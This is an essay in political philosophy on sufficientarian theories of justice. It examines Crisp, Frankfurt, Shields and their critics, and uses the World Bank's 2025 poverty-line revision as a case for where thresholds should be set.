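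The compassion of Crisp's spectator differs from everyday compassion, which people feel most strongly for suffering they can see, and may feel for a rich friend with a bad headache. The spectator gives no extra weight to people who are nearby. She would want to relieve the friend's headache out of ordinary benevolence, which counts everyone's welfare equally, rather than out of compassion.

Crisp thinks this compassion extends beyond need. He imagines a society in which many people flourish while a poor minority has all its needs met, including needs that are not basic, and he thinks compassion still favors giving the minority some of the others' wealth. But it is hard to say what the minority lacks, apart from what their neighbors have. If the spectator feels compassion because the neighbors are wealthier, she is responding to inequality. Crisp could say that the minority's welfare is low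 regardless of what others have, but then he has to say how much welfare is enough. Intuitively, he thinks eighty years of high-quality life on this planet is enough for any being. He admits that it is hard to know whether a spectator would agree if she knew of trillions of beings elsewhere with far better lives.

An absolute welfare threshold also has odd results for animals. Crisp imagines a threshold of 5, a thousand humans in considerable pain at level 6, and a contented dog at level 3. His principle favors better biscuits for the dog over relief for the humans. He is prepared to take this result seriously, and says he can even bring himself to feel something like compassion for contented animals.

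More fundamentally, compassion for people below the threshold does not support the negative thesis. Crisp himself says that such compassion has no implication for what should happen above the threshold. The spectator might feel no compassion for either of two people and still think one of them had been treated unfairly.

Crisp's two articles are also hard to reconcile. In the first, he does not give the spectator the virtue of justice, because what justice requires is in dispute. In the second, he says that her compassion is a modified kind that "tracks" just claims. If so, we must know whether the Rich have a just claim to priority before we can know what she would feel, so her feelings cannot be evidence that they have none. Segall, in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, goes further and argues that no fundamental value can support the claim that lifting people to a threshold in itself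 makes an outcome better.

### Frankfurt's diagnosis: poverty mistaken for inequality

Without support from compassion, the negative thesis rests mostly on intuitions about cases. Many people have the opposite intuition, that large inequalities are wrong, which Frankfurt tried to explain away in 1987. He observed that hardly anyone is disturbed by the gap between the well-to-do and the rich. When a gap does disturb people, he argued, it is because those at the bottom are poor, not because they have less than others.

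One of Frankfurt's examples was Ronald Dworkin, a leading egalitarian philosopher who had written that the United States fell far short of equality. As evidence, Dworkin pointed to Americans who were chronically unemployed or earned less than any realistic poverty line. Frankfurt replied that this was evidence of poverty. He thought Dworkin was really concerned that these people could not earn a decent living.

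Frankfurt read a case of Thomas Nagel's in the same way. Nagel, quoted in *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995), imagined having one healthy, happy child and another with a painful handicap. The family could move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. The first child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the second would from the city. Nagel thought there was still an egalitarian reason to choose the city. Frankfurt thought the reason was the second child's bad condition, which would be just as urgent if there were no sibling to compare him with.

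Both readings are plausible, and they should make egalitarians more careful about their examples. But in both cases the people who have less are also badly off, so neither case can show whether inequality matters by itself. To test that, we need a case in which no one is badly off. Suppose Nagel's second child is healthy and happy, and the first is healthier and happier still. If the parent now has no reason to favor the second child, Frankfurt is right that inequality never matters in itself. His diagnosis shows that people often confuse inequality with want, but not whether the parent has such a reason.

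Frankfurt himself seems to have been somewhat drawn to the idea that inequality is objectionable. *Why Equality Matters*, a review of his 2015 book in The New Rambler, quotes his admission that sometimes "economic inequality just seems wrong". It also repeats Nagel's question of how it could not be an evil that some people have radically worse prospects from birth than others.

Crisp also tries to discredit the egalitarian intuition by tracing it to resentment. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who finds no berries and is angry with a companion who has found plenty. The anger would subside if the companion dropped them all in a pond. The hunter-gatherer feels the same when another child outdoes his child, and then when one stranger outdoes another, until the feeling becomes a principle of fairness. Temkin finds this deeply implausible, since nobody comes to share a neighbor's resentment without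 first thinking it reasonable. Crisp replies that he means a more primitive sort of sympathy. Even if he is right about the history, compassion presumably grew out of instinctive feelings too. If such an origin discredits fairness, it should also make us doubt Crisp's compassionate spectator.

### Advantages that nobody has earned

The indifference objection uses cases that Frankfurt's diagnosis leaves out, in which nobody is in want but the inequality still seems unfair. Knight finds versions of the objection in work by Temkin, Arneson, Casal and Nils Holtug. In their examples everyone has enough, but some people are much better off merely because of the family they were born into, or because others have suffered racial or religious discrimination.

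Axelsen and Nielsen quote Temkin's example of two people with "plenty" who apply for the same job. The employer rejects one of them because of his race or religion. The rejected applicant is not needy and will have a fulfilling life whatever happens, but Temkin thinks the employer has obviously treated him unjustly.

Frankfurt could reply that the employer failed to treat the applicant with the respect due to any human being, and that this would be wrong however well off both applicants were. This reply is harder to apply to family of birth. Parents who pass on money, contacts and confidence need not disrespect anyone, yet a child born to less fortunate parents can still start far behind. If that is unfair, it is unfair because of how advantages are distributed.

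Casal attacks the Beverly Hills case. According to Axelsen and Nielsen, she points out that the negative thesis applies to the gap between the super-rich and people who have only just enough, as well as the gap between the super-rich and the rich. Crisp uses a threshold of 25 in another example, so suppose the Rich are at 26 instead of 80. If the two groups are the same size and each person would gain 2 units, Crisp's principle still gives no reason to prefer raising people from 26 to 28 over raising people from 90 to 92. Far fewer readers will agree with him about this than about the original case.

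Lasse Nielsen (2017), who defends sufficiency, concedes that even very general versions of the view are always vulnerable to an objection about the super-rich and those who barely have enough. A sufficientarian could raise the threshold until people just above it no longer seemed to have a complaint, or adopt Shields's shift thesis. *Why not More Equality?* notes that this thesis is compatible with the claim that inequalities above the threshold can be unjust.

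The objection also applies to burdens, and *What is Wrong with Sufficiency?* (2019) distinguishes this burden-driven version from the benefit-driven one. Suppose a town has to pay for a bridge, and any resident could pay the whole cost and still have enough. The negative thesis gives the town no reason to charge its billionaires rather than its schoolteachers. The town could still charge the billionaires because they would lose less welfare, but that reason disappears if the losses would be equal.

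Temkin thinks a fair test of Crisp's view needs people who have excellent lives but are unequal in things that matter. He describes his two daughters, Andrea and Becky, as intelligent, healthy and successful, with many friends. Andrea is a little better off in every respect, though not because she deserves to be. She also happens to find a $20 bill on every weekly walk, which delights her. Becky never finds one, but she does not envy her sister and may not even know about the money. If Temkin saw a bill on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, so that Becky could find it. He feels no compassion for Becky, whose life is splendid, but he thinks it unfair that she is worse off through no fault or choice of her own.

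Crisp would also prefer Becky to find the money, but his reason is that the novelty would give her more pleasure than another windfall would give Andrea. Temkin could remove this explanation by stipulating that they would enjoy it equally. Crisp then changes the case so that Temkin cannot get the bill to Becky but could kick it into a stream before Andrea reaches it. If the inequality is bad in itself, there is some reason to kick it. Crisp cannot accept that, and he suspects that many other people cannot either. This is the leveling-down objection, that egalitarians see something good in making the better off worse off even when nobody gains.

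Temkin regards equality as one value among several, so he can say that there is a reason to kick the bill into the stream but that Andrea's pleasure outweighs it. A prioritarian sees no good at all in destroying the money, since nobody benefits, but would still rather Becky found it than Andrea. Temkin admits that prioritarians have to explain why Becky's being worse off should matter at this level, and repeating that she is worse off is not much of an explanation. But Crisp's best argument against equality, the stream example, does not count against prioritarianism, which is the view the Beverly Hills case was supposed to refute.

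### Hidden shortfalls: duress, satiation and contentment

Some sufficientarians argue that the people who seem to have a complaint do not really have enough, so sufficientarians need not accept that these inequalities are harmless. Axelsen and Nielsen, who develop this reply most fully, say that people have enough when they are free from duress. By duress they mean significant pressure against succeeding in central areas of life that would impede any normal human being. These areas include health, housing, education, respectful social relations and political freedom. Each has its own threshold, and having plenty in one does not make up for falling short in another.

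By this standard, Temkin's rejected applicant does not have enough. The employer has treated his race or religion as inferior, which threatens his social standing and self-respect. His money cannot compensate for this, so he is under duress.

Axelsen and Nielsen make a similar point about goods whose value to one person depends on how much others have. They imagine a society that gives its aristocrats a second vote and leaves the plebs with one each. No pleb has lost a vote, but each now has less influence and is officially marked as inferior. Having enough votes therefore means having as many as everyone else. Housing is different, because someone in a decent apartment can have a successful life even if others live in mansions.

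Axelsen and Nielsen apply this distinction to Casal's version of the Beverly Hills case. They think the gap between the super-rich and those with barely enough looks unjust because great wealth usually brings political influence, status and better access to health care and education. If a society could break those links, the super-rich might own yachts that others could not afford, but nobody would be under duress. Axelsen and Nielsen say they would then not object to the gap.

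This probably deals with most of the inequalities that trouble people in practice. It handles discrimination less well than it first appears to, because it explains the wrong by its effects. Suppose the employer's motive never comes to light, and the rejected applicant finds an equally good job the next day. He has not faced pressure that would impede a normal person, but the employer has still treated him unjustly. Axelsen and Nielsen could count every act of discrimination as duress whatever its effects, but duress would then no longer mean significant pressure. They also have little to say about two children who are both free from duress when one has much better prospects because of her parents. If the gap does not affect anyone's standing, they must say that it is no injustice, which applies the negative thesis without defending it.

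Axelsen and Nielsen recognize that their theory may look like "an egalitarian wolf in sufficientarian sheep's clothing". They attribute the resemblance to the present distribution, which is so unjust that egalitarians and sufficientarians want to change it in much the same way. Their point about yachts separates them from egalitarians, but each time they reclassify a troubling inequality as a shortfall, they concede that the original threshold was too simple.

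Nielsen, whom Knight quotes, gives another reply by placing the threshold at the point of satiation. If two people have both reached it, one may have more wine, but neither has more of anything that matters to justice, so no relevant inequality remains. Crisp cannot use this defense, because his Rich are only at 80 on a scale that goes up to 101.

The reply works best for things with a natural maximum, such as being free from pain or having an equal vote. It works less well for a long and healthy life, because someone who can expect eighty good years would still be better off with ninety. Nielsen could place the threshold so high that hardly anyone reaches it, or say that the extra ten years are irrelevant to justice. An egalitarian who thinks it unfair that only some people get those years will want an argument that they are irrelevant.

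Huseby relies on his point that large gaps can push people below the threshold by making them less content. Knight accepts that such effects may in practice make sufficiency "moderately averse to inequalities", in Huseby's words. But this aversion depends on how people happen to react. Becky is unaware of Andrea's luck or happy about it, so Huseby's view gives her father no reason to move his foot. A government could also satisfy the view by keeping the super-rich out of sight or persuading everyone else not to mind, though neither would make an unfair inequality fairer.

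### Does inequality harm people who are not poor?

The more harm large gaps do, therefore, the more equality a sufficientarian should want in practice. Deveaux (2017) uses such harms to challenge sufficientarianism in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality's Harms*. Axelsen and Nielsen defend the negative thesis but also take these harms seriously. They cite Michael Marmot's *The Status Syndrome*, on how social standing affects health and longevity, and *The Spirit Level*, in which Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett argue that more unequal rich countries tend to have worse health and less trust.

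Comparisons between countries can be misleading, though, because extra money may improve people's health less the more they already have. Suppose the number of healthy years people have after 60 is the square root of their income in thousands of dollars. In one country, two people earn $169,000 each and have 13 healthy years each. In another, the total income is the same, but one person earns $49,000 and has 7 healthy years, while the other earns $289,000 and has 17, for an average of 12. The unequal country has worse average health even though nobody's health depends on anyone else's income.

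To show that the gap itself does harm, researchers would need to compare people with similar incomes in more and less unequal places, and rule out other differences such as the quality of public services. Studies of trust face the same problem if people trust others more readily when they themselves have more money. In the invented example there would still be a good reason to redistribute, because the poorer person would gain more healthy years than the richer one lost. But a utilitarian could give that reason without objecting to inequality.

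If the gap itself does cause harm, the consequences for a sufficientarian depend on what the threshold measures. A government that uses an income threshold might conclude that everyone above it has enough, without noticing that some of them are ill because others are so much richer. A government that measures health would notice, and could have strong reasons to narrow the gap if it pushed people below the health threshold. If people's health got worse but was still good enough, the government could still regret the lost years of life, but the negative thesis would rule out any reason of equality or priority to care who had lost them.

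## Shields's proposal: reasons that change at the threshold

Liam Shields thinks the indifference objection will always have force against the negative thesis, so he gives up the thesis but remains a sufficientarian. In his 2012 article and his 2016 book *Just Enough*, he argues that having enough can matter in its own right without being the only thing that matters.

In *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift*, Nielsen (2017) adapts one of the book's examples to show what the negative thesis leaves out. Six people each need 5 units to have enough. In one distribution, all six have 5. In another, one has 5 and the rest have 1,000. The second is far better for five people and worse for nobody, but someone who accepts no distributive principle above the threshold has no reason to prefer it. Letting the larger total break the tie, as Knight allows, would settle this case but not cases about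 burdens, such as who should pay for the town's bridge. *Why not More Equality?* quotes Shields's complaint that people who accept the negative thesis cannot condemn policies that take more from the worse off of two people who both have enough.

### A break in the curve

Shields keeps the positive thesis. In his wording, we have weighty reasons, and not merely instrumental ones, to secure at least enough of some good for people. He adds the shift thesis, which he restates in *Reply to Critics* (2017) as the claim that reaching the threshold brings a "discontinuity in the rate of change of the marginal weight of our reasons" for giving a person more.

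The marginal weight is the strength of our reason to give someone one more unit. It usually falls as the person becomes better off. According to the shift thesis, the rate at which it falls changes abruptly at the threshold.

An invented function makes this concrete. Let the threshold be 100, and let the weight of one more unit for a person at level x be:

- 5 − 0.03x, if x is 100 or less
- 2 − 0.005(x − 100), if x is between 100 and 500

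The table compares this function with two others. The smooth prioritarian curve is 500/(100 + x). The cut-off curve matches the shift curve below 100 and is zero at 100 and above.

| Recipient's level | Shift at 100 | Smooth prioritarian curve | Cut-off at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 150 | 1.75 | 2 | 0 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 0 |

On the shift curve, the weight falls by 1.5 for every 50 units a person gains below the threshold, but by only 0.25 for every 50 units above it. On the smooth curve, the weight also falls more and more slowly, but the slope never changes suddenly. On the cut-off curve, the weight is still close to 2 just below the threshold and then drops to zero.

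Benefits above the threshold still count on the shift curve, and they count more for people who have less. A unit of benefit has a weight of 1.95 for someone at 110 and 1 for someone at 300. The curve also avoids one of Casal's complaints, quoted by Timmer, that people "suddenly plummet" from absolute priority to none when they reach the threshold. The weight falls only from 2.03 at level 99 to 1.995 at level 101. But many sufficientarians would like crossing the threshold to make more of a difference than this.

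Shields means his definition to cover much starker views too, including the negative thesis, on which our reasons shift from some distributive reasons below the threshold to none above it. Benbaji had described a gentler shift in *Sufficiency or Priority?* (2006). On his "weak sufficientarianism", priority for the worse off shrinks as they approach the threshold and reaches zero there. If all benefits above the threshold count equally, the curve slopes down to 100 and is flat afterwards. Shields's own versions, which he calls positive shift-sufficientarianism, keep some distributive principle above the threshold.

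### Where a shift could come from

Shields offers two explanations for why reasons change at the threshold. One is that some reasons are satiable, an idea he takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A satiable reason can be completely met, after which it has no more force. Someone who needs money for a bus ticket has no further claim on that ground once she has the fare, though she may have other claims to money.

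The shift curve in the table fits this explanation exactly, because it is the sum of two reasons' weights. One is an ordinary prioritarian reason with a weight of 2.5 − 0.005x, which applies on both sides of the threshold. The other has a weight of 2.5 − 0.025x, which falls to zero at 100, and this is why the curve's slope changes there. At level 50 the weights are 2.25 and 1.25, for a total of 3.5. At level 150 only the first reason applies, with a weight of 1.75.

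The other explanation uses two reasons that persist however much people have. One has a constant weight, which Shields sets at 5, and the other diminishes as people have more. The diminishing reason is stronger at low levels but eventually falls below the constant one, at a point Shields calls a shift.

Whether this crossing counts as a shift depends on how the two reasons combine. Suppose one reason has a constant weight of 5 and the diminishing reason has a weight of 9 − 0.04x, so that the two are equal at 100. If both favor giving the person more, their total weight is 14 − 0.04x, which is a straight line. If they conflict, the difference between them is 4 − 0.04x, which is also a straight line. This difference turns negative above 100, so the right decision changes there, but the slope does not. The slope changes at 100 only if the stronger reason alone determines the weight. Crossing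 reasons can therefore give us a threshold for decisions without satisfying the shift thesis as Shields defines it.

His main example of crossing reasons is child custody. In Axelsen, Nielsen and Vandamme's summary (*Introduction*, 2017), the child's interests come first until her upbringing is good enough, and then the parent's interest in keeping her matters more than her interest in the best possible upbringing. Shields counts a parent as good enough if the child's gain from moving to the best available alternative, after including the costs of separating them, would not outweigh the parent's interest in raising her. This is a sensible way to think about custody, but it makes the threshold relative. A home that is good enough where the alternatives are poor could fall short where they are excellent, yet sufficientarians usually say they care about how well off a person is in absolute terms.

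Different principles can also apply above and below a threshold. Below it, the worse off might have priority, while above it we might aim for equality or hold people responsible for their choices. In Timmer's example from education, we might care about gaps in schooling below the threshold because being educated is good for a child, and above it because rich parents can buy their children an advantage over other children. Herlitz (2019), in *The indispensability of sufficientarianism*, argues that only a sufficientarian framework can properly analyze what we owe to people who are badly off through their own faults and choices. For instance, a reckless driver who crashes has a claim to an ambulance but perhaps not to a new car.

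This kind of change is hard to express in Shields's terms. If equality matters above the threshold, the importance of a benefit depends on what other people have, which a curve for one person's level can't show. Huseby (2017), in *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*, notices that Shields sometimes writes as if only the weight of a reason changes at the threshold and sometimes as if one reason replaces another. Shields says that "a change in the nature of our reasons" is shorthand, and that he needs the technical definition to distinguish his view from prioritarianism. But the shorthand describes the switch to equality better than the definition does.

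### Enough autonomy to be free

Shields's main candidate for a satiable reason concerns autonomy, by which he means living by one's own authentic judgments. A person has enough autonomy when she is well informed, can give reasons for her views, and is disposed to exchange reasons with others in public deliberation. She need not know everything herself. A house buyer, for example, can choose freely without working out the risks herself if she knows how to find a surveyor to assess them.

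Shields argues that a person needs a certain amount of autonomy because without it her beliefs and actions are not free. Once she has that much, the interest in freedom gives no further reason to make her more autonomous, although greater autonomy might still make her happier. He imagines a woman, Bernadette, who has many options, can plan years ahead, and usually notices when her judgments contradict one another. Whether anyone should promote Bernadette's autonomy further depends on whether it would improve her welfare.

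The principle matters in disputes about compulsory schooling. Parents in traditional communities may say their children are already on the way to a flourishing life, so the state has no reason to make them stay at school. Shields grants that such a life can go very well but says the children must also be free. In the symposium, Danielle Zwarthoed replies that a minimum of autonomy may be necessary for living well, in which case welfare alone could justify the schooling. Shields finds it implausible that a good life requires autonomy. He adds that any minimum low enough to be believable would be too low to settle the disputes, because the parents often ask for exemptions only when their children are almost teenagers.

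Mills (2017), in *On the Limits of the Principle of Sufficient Autonomy*, argues that the principle gives people too little protection because it guards against coercion by others but not against self-deception. Shields answers that deliberating with others prevents some self-deception. He adds that he only needs to show that autonomy has one threshold of this kind, and does not claim that it covers every threat to autonomy.

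A more serious difficulty is that sufficient autonomy may matter only as a means to freedom, in which case it fails Shields's own positive thesis. He replies that nothing else could take its place among the conditions of freedom. But nothing else could take oxygen's place in keeping people alive either, and oxygen is still only a means. His better answer is that sufficient autonomy is part of being free, so a full description of a free society has to mention it.

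### What the critics asked

These exchanges appeared in a 2017 symposium on *Just Enough* in the journal *Law, Ethics and Philosophy*. Nielsen asks how the reason to bring people up to the threshold combines with other reasons. He redraws Shields's bent curve as two lines, a strong one that stops at the threshold and a weaker one that starts there, and points out that we need an account of how the two compare. Suppose the threshold is 2. One person is at 3 and has a strong claim because she has acted responsibly, while another is at 1.5. If we weigh the reasons against each other, we may have to help the first person instead of the person at 1.5. Nielsen thinks a sufficientarian should not accept this.

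The alternative is to give absolute priority to people below the threshold. In the book's original version of the six-person example, one person has only 3 units while the other five have 1,000. Absolute priority implies that it would be better for all six to have 5, and this implication led Shields to reject the older view.

Shields chooses to weigh the reasons, which brings him close to weighted sufficientarianism. He does not believe that even the smallest disadvantage matters more than every other possible benefit. He adds that if only people who put sufficiency above everything counted as sufficientarians, then only people who put equality above everything would count as egalitarians, and those egalitarians could not answer the leveling-down objection. This is a good reason not to restrict the name "sufficientarian", but it does not answer Nielsen's question about weights. On the curve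 in the table, a unit at level 50 counts twice as much as a unit at level 150, but a curve on which it counted two hundred times as much could satisfy the shift thesis equally well.

Nielsen also doubts that anyone needs a shift. He thinks examples like the one with 1,000 units depend on an "illusion of numbers". Shields suggests that people who pay the top rate of income tax have enough, so level 5 might stand for a secure income, good health, decent housing and good schools for one's children. Nielsen cannot see what a life two hundred times better than that would be. Rich people may have two hundred times as much money, but not two hundred times as much health or freedom. Nielsen assumes that there is a point of satiation, above which extra resources make no difference to justice.

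Shields replies that large numbers only make the point vivid, and that smaller gaps would also make it. He also thinks it is irrelevant whether huge gaps are possible, because the negative thesis implies that they would not matter if they existed. He compares Nielsen's defense to defending utilitarianism by denying that slavery could ever maximize welfare. The point about smaller gaps is more damaging, since ten extra years of healthy life are easy to imagine.

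Nielsen's argument that benefits above and below the threshold cannot be compared is weaker still. He says the value of four loaves of bread depends on whether whoever receives them is short of food. That is true, but anyone who concludes that the loaves are worth more to a hungry person has compared the two benefits.

Huseby is sympathetic to the principle of sufficient autonomy but cannot find its threshold. If "enough" means fully autonomous, there may be no reason left to give anyone more, and Shields would be left with the negative thesis. If it means something less, Shields has to say how much less, and Huseby finds several answers in the book. One is that people have enough when they could become fully autonomous if they chose, as the house buyer could by calling a surveyor. Huseby thinks that is full autonomy for all practical purposes. Another is that people have enough when we can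 respect their answer when asked if they want more autonomy. That is too low, because severely oppressed people with very few options can already answer it.

Shields says that a person can have enough autonomy to be free and still gain more. He does not specify the level further, because he thinks a moral principle can be vague and still be true. That is reasonable in general, but vagueness is awkward for a thesis about discontinuity. If the reason to promote autonomy fades gradually around the threshold, the curve also bends gradually and has no break. To keep the break, Shields would have to say that the reason runs out at a definite point, even though we cannot tell exactly where.

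In *Why not More Equality?*, Pierre-Étienne Vandamme asks what Shields thinks about the inequalities that remain once everyone has enough. Frankfurt is indifferent to them because he does not think they are unjust. Vandamme calls Shields agnostic, meaning that Shields either does not know whether they are unjust or declines to say. Vandamme suggests that an agnostic might concentrate on deprivation for practical reasons, for example because it is urgent or because fellow citizens are more willing to support a decent minimum than full equality.

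Shields accepts part of this description. His definition is agnostic because it has to cover many theories, but he is skeptical of indifference and thinks some distributive principle applies above the threshold. He has not argued for a particular one, though he says elsewhere in the reply that equality matters. He also rejects the practical reasons as a basis for justice, since the most feasible policy is often to leave everything as it is. In a later survey, *Sufficientarianism* (2020), he argues that sufficientarian theories are more plausible when they accommodate equality and other values.

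Shields therefore agrees with the critics, writing that a single sufficientarian principle could at most be part of a complete theory of distribution. Vandamme thinks this amounts to admitting that there are no good reasons for the negative thesis, and doubts it will persuade anyone who already accepts that thesis.

### Is it prioritarianism with a kink?

Shields has given up so much that he needs to show how his view differs from prioritarianism. The shift curve gives extra weight to worse-off people at every level from 0 to 500, so it is prioritarian by the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025).

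Shields calls a bent curve like this one non-uniform prioritarianism. He argues that only the shift thesis can explain the bend, so any prioritarian who accepts the bend has accepted a principle of sufficiency. Huseby reports Gustaf Arrhenius's opposite suggestion that prioritarianism consists of many small shifts and that Shields's theory, with only one, is a minimal form of prioritarianism. Huseby finds this plausible but still treats the theory as sufficientarian.

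Comparing how the two views rank distributions is unlikely to settle this. A prioritarian could draw a smooth curve that follows Shields's two lines almost everywhere and rounds off the corner between 99.9 and 100.1. The two views would then give the same answer in practically every choice a government could face. But Shields puts the bend at 100 because one of our reasons for helping people stops applying there, and he would move it to 80 if the reason stopped applying at 80. A prioritarian who gave the same explanation would disagree with him only about what to call the view, while one who denied that any such reason stops applying would disagree with him about justice.

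A shift that replaces priority with equality is not prioritarian, because prioritarians do not care how one person compares with another. But it may be too close to egalitarianism. Nielsen says that if sufficiency comes first and fairness takes over above the threshold, the result is no different from Temkin's view, which combines equality with other values. He thinks it would be strange to call Temkin a sufficientarian, because egalitarians and sufficientarians disagree substantively about the value of equality.

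Timmer is willing to call Temkin a sufficientarian. On Timmer's definition, a sufficientarian makes a priority claim, a continuum claim and a deficiency claim. Temkin allows that the urgency of great suffering or need may explain much of the priority we give to people in that condition. Timmer counts a theorist as a sufficientarian even if they give a threshold only a minor role, so the dispute with Temkin is about the rest of Temkin's theory.

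Each of Timmer's claims excludes a different rival. Prioritarians reject the priority claim, because they give more weight to lower levels without singling out any range of levels. Rawls accepts the priority claim but rejects the continuum claim, because he ranks different goods. Timmer uses Rawls's agreement with sufficientarians on priority to answer the charge that they make a fetish of thresholds. The deficiency claim excludes anyone who would favor people above the threshold over people below it. Shields's two theses do not clearly exclude that view. Suppose every unit of benefit has a weight of 2 below the threshold and 3 above it. There is still a weighty reason to secure enough for people, and there is a shift at the threshold, but the shift favors people who already have enough. Shields obviously does not intend this, but Timmer's definition has the advantage of ruling it out.

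However, Timmer's definition does not settle the dispute about the kink. Every unit below 100 counts for more than every unit above it on both the smooth prioritarian curve and the shift curve. To tell them apart, Timmer also has to ask whether the lower range has priority for its own sake, which is a question about reasons that we cannot answer from the shape of the curve.

Timmer points out that the negative thesis can mean that no distributive principle applies above the threshold, that people below it have absolute priority, or both. Shields rejects both claims, but a sufficientarian could reject the first and keep the second. She could care about equality among people who have enough and still hold that no benefit to them, however large, outweighs the smallest benefit to someone who does not have enough. Shields concedes to Nielsen that a version of the old objection would still apply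 to this view, because it counts against absolute priority as well as the negative thesis.

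## The international poverty line: where should a threshold go?

In June 2025, the World Bank raised its international poverty line, the level of daily consumption below which it counts a person as extremely poor, from $2.15 to $3.00. Its count for 2022 rose from 713 million people to 838 million, although people's circumstances that year had not changed. Anyone who thinks that having enough matters morally has to say how much is enough, and the Bank is one of the few institutions that have had to choose a number for the whole world and explain it in public.

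The international poverty line dates from 1990, when researchers converted the national poverty lines of some very poor countries into a common currency and found that six of them came to about $1 a day. The method has changed little, according to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025). The Bank's economists convert the national lines of low-income countries into international dollars, which adjust for differences in the cost of living, and take the median. In 2025, the median of 23 such lines was Burkina Faso's, at $3.04 a day, which they rounded to $3.00. Each national line is usually based on an estimate of what basic needs cost, including a basket of the foods people actually eat and an allowance for other things such as clothing and shelter.

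Part of the increase came from the switch from 2017 to 2021 dollars. The Bank estimates that new price data alone would have raised the line by about 35 cents, to $2.50. The other 50 cents came largely from higher national lines. *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption* (Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2025) explains that many poor countries had improved their household surveys. A better survey picks up consumption that an older one missed, such as meals outside the home, so people appear to consume more, and governments then raise their poverty lines to match. The World Bank therefore denies that the higher line reflects "rising ambitions of what it means to be non-poor".

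The 125 million people added to the 2022 count are the net effect of new prices, a new line and new surveys. The count rose by 111 million in Sub-Saharan Africa but fell by 45 million in South Asia, where a new Indian survey had found higher consumption. To separate the effect of the line, *$3 a day* (2025), from the research site Our World in Data, considers a line that had only kept pace with American inflation. That line would have been $2.38, and about 540 million people would have been below it in 2024, compared with 817 million at $3.00. The same update found that the world's poorest people were slightly better off than economists had thought.

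The Bank's choices were defensible, but others would have been too. In an earlier analysis, the World Bank found that the old median came to $2.15 whether it used the 11 poorest countries or the 41 poorest. However, a commission under the economist Anthony Atkinson had advised the Bank not to change the line until 2030. Michailis Moatsos recalls this advice in The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025). He points out that the Bank has put India's poverty rate for 2011 at 22.83%, 16.22% and 27.12%, using three successive sets of prices. Changes to the line explain only part of this variation, because the Bank also revised its measure of Indian consumption for that year, but Indians' actual living standards in 2011 were the same under all three estimates.

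Many people live close to the line. Marques (2025), in *The Impact of 2021 PPPs on the Analysis of Income and Poverty*, shows that where households cluster near a threshold, moving it slightly can change the poverty rate a lot, even if nobody has lost any income. New surveys can also change the number of people counted as poor when the line stays the same. The World Bank (2026) added 21 million people to its 2024 figure for one region because of a new survey in Pakistan. Its latest global figure, from its *Poverty* overview, is 811 million for 2026.

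The number of extremely poor people therefore depends partly on a convention, but the number of people who lack enough may not. A woman who lives on $2.70 a day in 2021 prices is extremely poor if the line is $3.00, but not if it is $2.38 or $2.50. A sufficientarian has no reason to think that her claim to help began in June 2025. She either already lacked enough or still has enough, and we cannot tell which from a statistical line. The Bank does not claim otherwise, and recommends that governments use their own national lines to decide whom to help. Treating the statistic as the moral threshold is dangerous. An aid agency that gave absolute priority to everyone below the Bank's line would have had to redirect its budget that June because Burkina Faso and its neighbors had better surveys.

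### Three complaints in one word

Critics often call sufficiency thresholds arbitrary, but they can mean three different things by it.

They may mean that we cannot find the threshold. Perhaps there is a definite amount that a person needs, but we lack the evidence to say whether it is closer to $2.50 or $3.00. Better surveys could help.

There may be no threshold to find. A person on $3.10 can buy slightly more than a person on $2.90, who can buy slightly more than a person on $2.70, and a life doesn't change from deprived to adequate at any point along the way. The philosopher Richard Arneson, whom Timmer quotes, objects in this way to the proposal that everyone should have enough for "meaningful agency". He says that agency comes in degrees and that no one level generates demands of justice. If he is right, more research will describe the gradual differences in more detail but won't identify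 a threshold.

Or they may accept that there is a real point but deny that it could matter as much as sufficientarians say. Complete freedom from pain is a real point, and a patient can often tell when she has reached it. But reducing one patient's agony to a dull ache seems more important than curing another patient's dull ache. Someone who preferred to cure the ache because only that patient would end up free of pain would be putting the threshold ahead of the amount of pain relieved.

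Timmer uses the word "arbitrariness" only for the complaint that we cannot establish the threshold's level, and discusses the other two complaints as the no-threshold and absolutism objections. The distinction matters because an answer to one objection may not answer another. For example, a vote in parliament could settle where a poverty line goes without giving anyone a reason to think that crossing it is very important.

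### Contentment, compassion, dignity and duress

For Frankfurt, a person has enough money when she is content with what she has, or when it is reasonable for her to be content with it. A person can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. Suppose Rosa lives on $5 a day and would be content with $15. If the test is actual contentment, a government could meet it by giving her another $10, or by raising her to believe that people like her should not expect more than $5, which would cost it nothing. A millionaire who is miserable without a second yacht would not have enough, and the government may owe the millionaire more than it owes Rosa.

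Frankfurt can avoid this by relying on his requirement that contentment be reasonable. Rosa can't reasonably be content with $5, even if she is, while the millionaire can reasonably be content with one yacht. But then we can't find the threshold by asking whether people are content. We need to know what makes it reasonable to stop wanting more, and the obvious answers, such as being healthy, secure and able to pursue a life one values, are themselves accounts of having enough.

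Crisp's threshold is the point at which an impartial spectator would stop feeling compassion. But compassion usually fades gradually, and it is hard to believe that a spectator who feels some for a person with seventy-nine good years would feel none for a person with eighty. Segall objects that compassion concerns the person who gives help, not the person who needs it. He imagines that Smith, who is below the threshold, strikes a vein of gold that lifts him above it. Nobody has shown any compassion, yet every sufficientarian thinks the outcome is better. Crisp could answer that the spectator would have felt compassion for Smith before the discovery but not after it, so her feelings do track the improvement. This is a fair reply, but it treats compassion as a way to detect when people lack enough, and we still need to know what counts as enough.

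Nussbaum starts from human dignity. In her view, a decent political order must secure a threshold level of ten central capabilities for every citizen, including life, bodily health, emotions, play and control over one's environment. Someone who falls short in even one suffers a basic injustice, however well she does in the rest. This standard is more informative than contentment, and Rosa's government could not meet it by changing her attitudes. But we cannot work out from the idea of dignity how much play is enough. Even a life "of normal length" is ambiguous, because the norm could be what people in Rosa's country usually reach or what modern medicine could give them.

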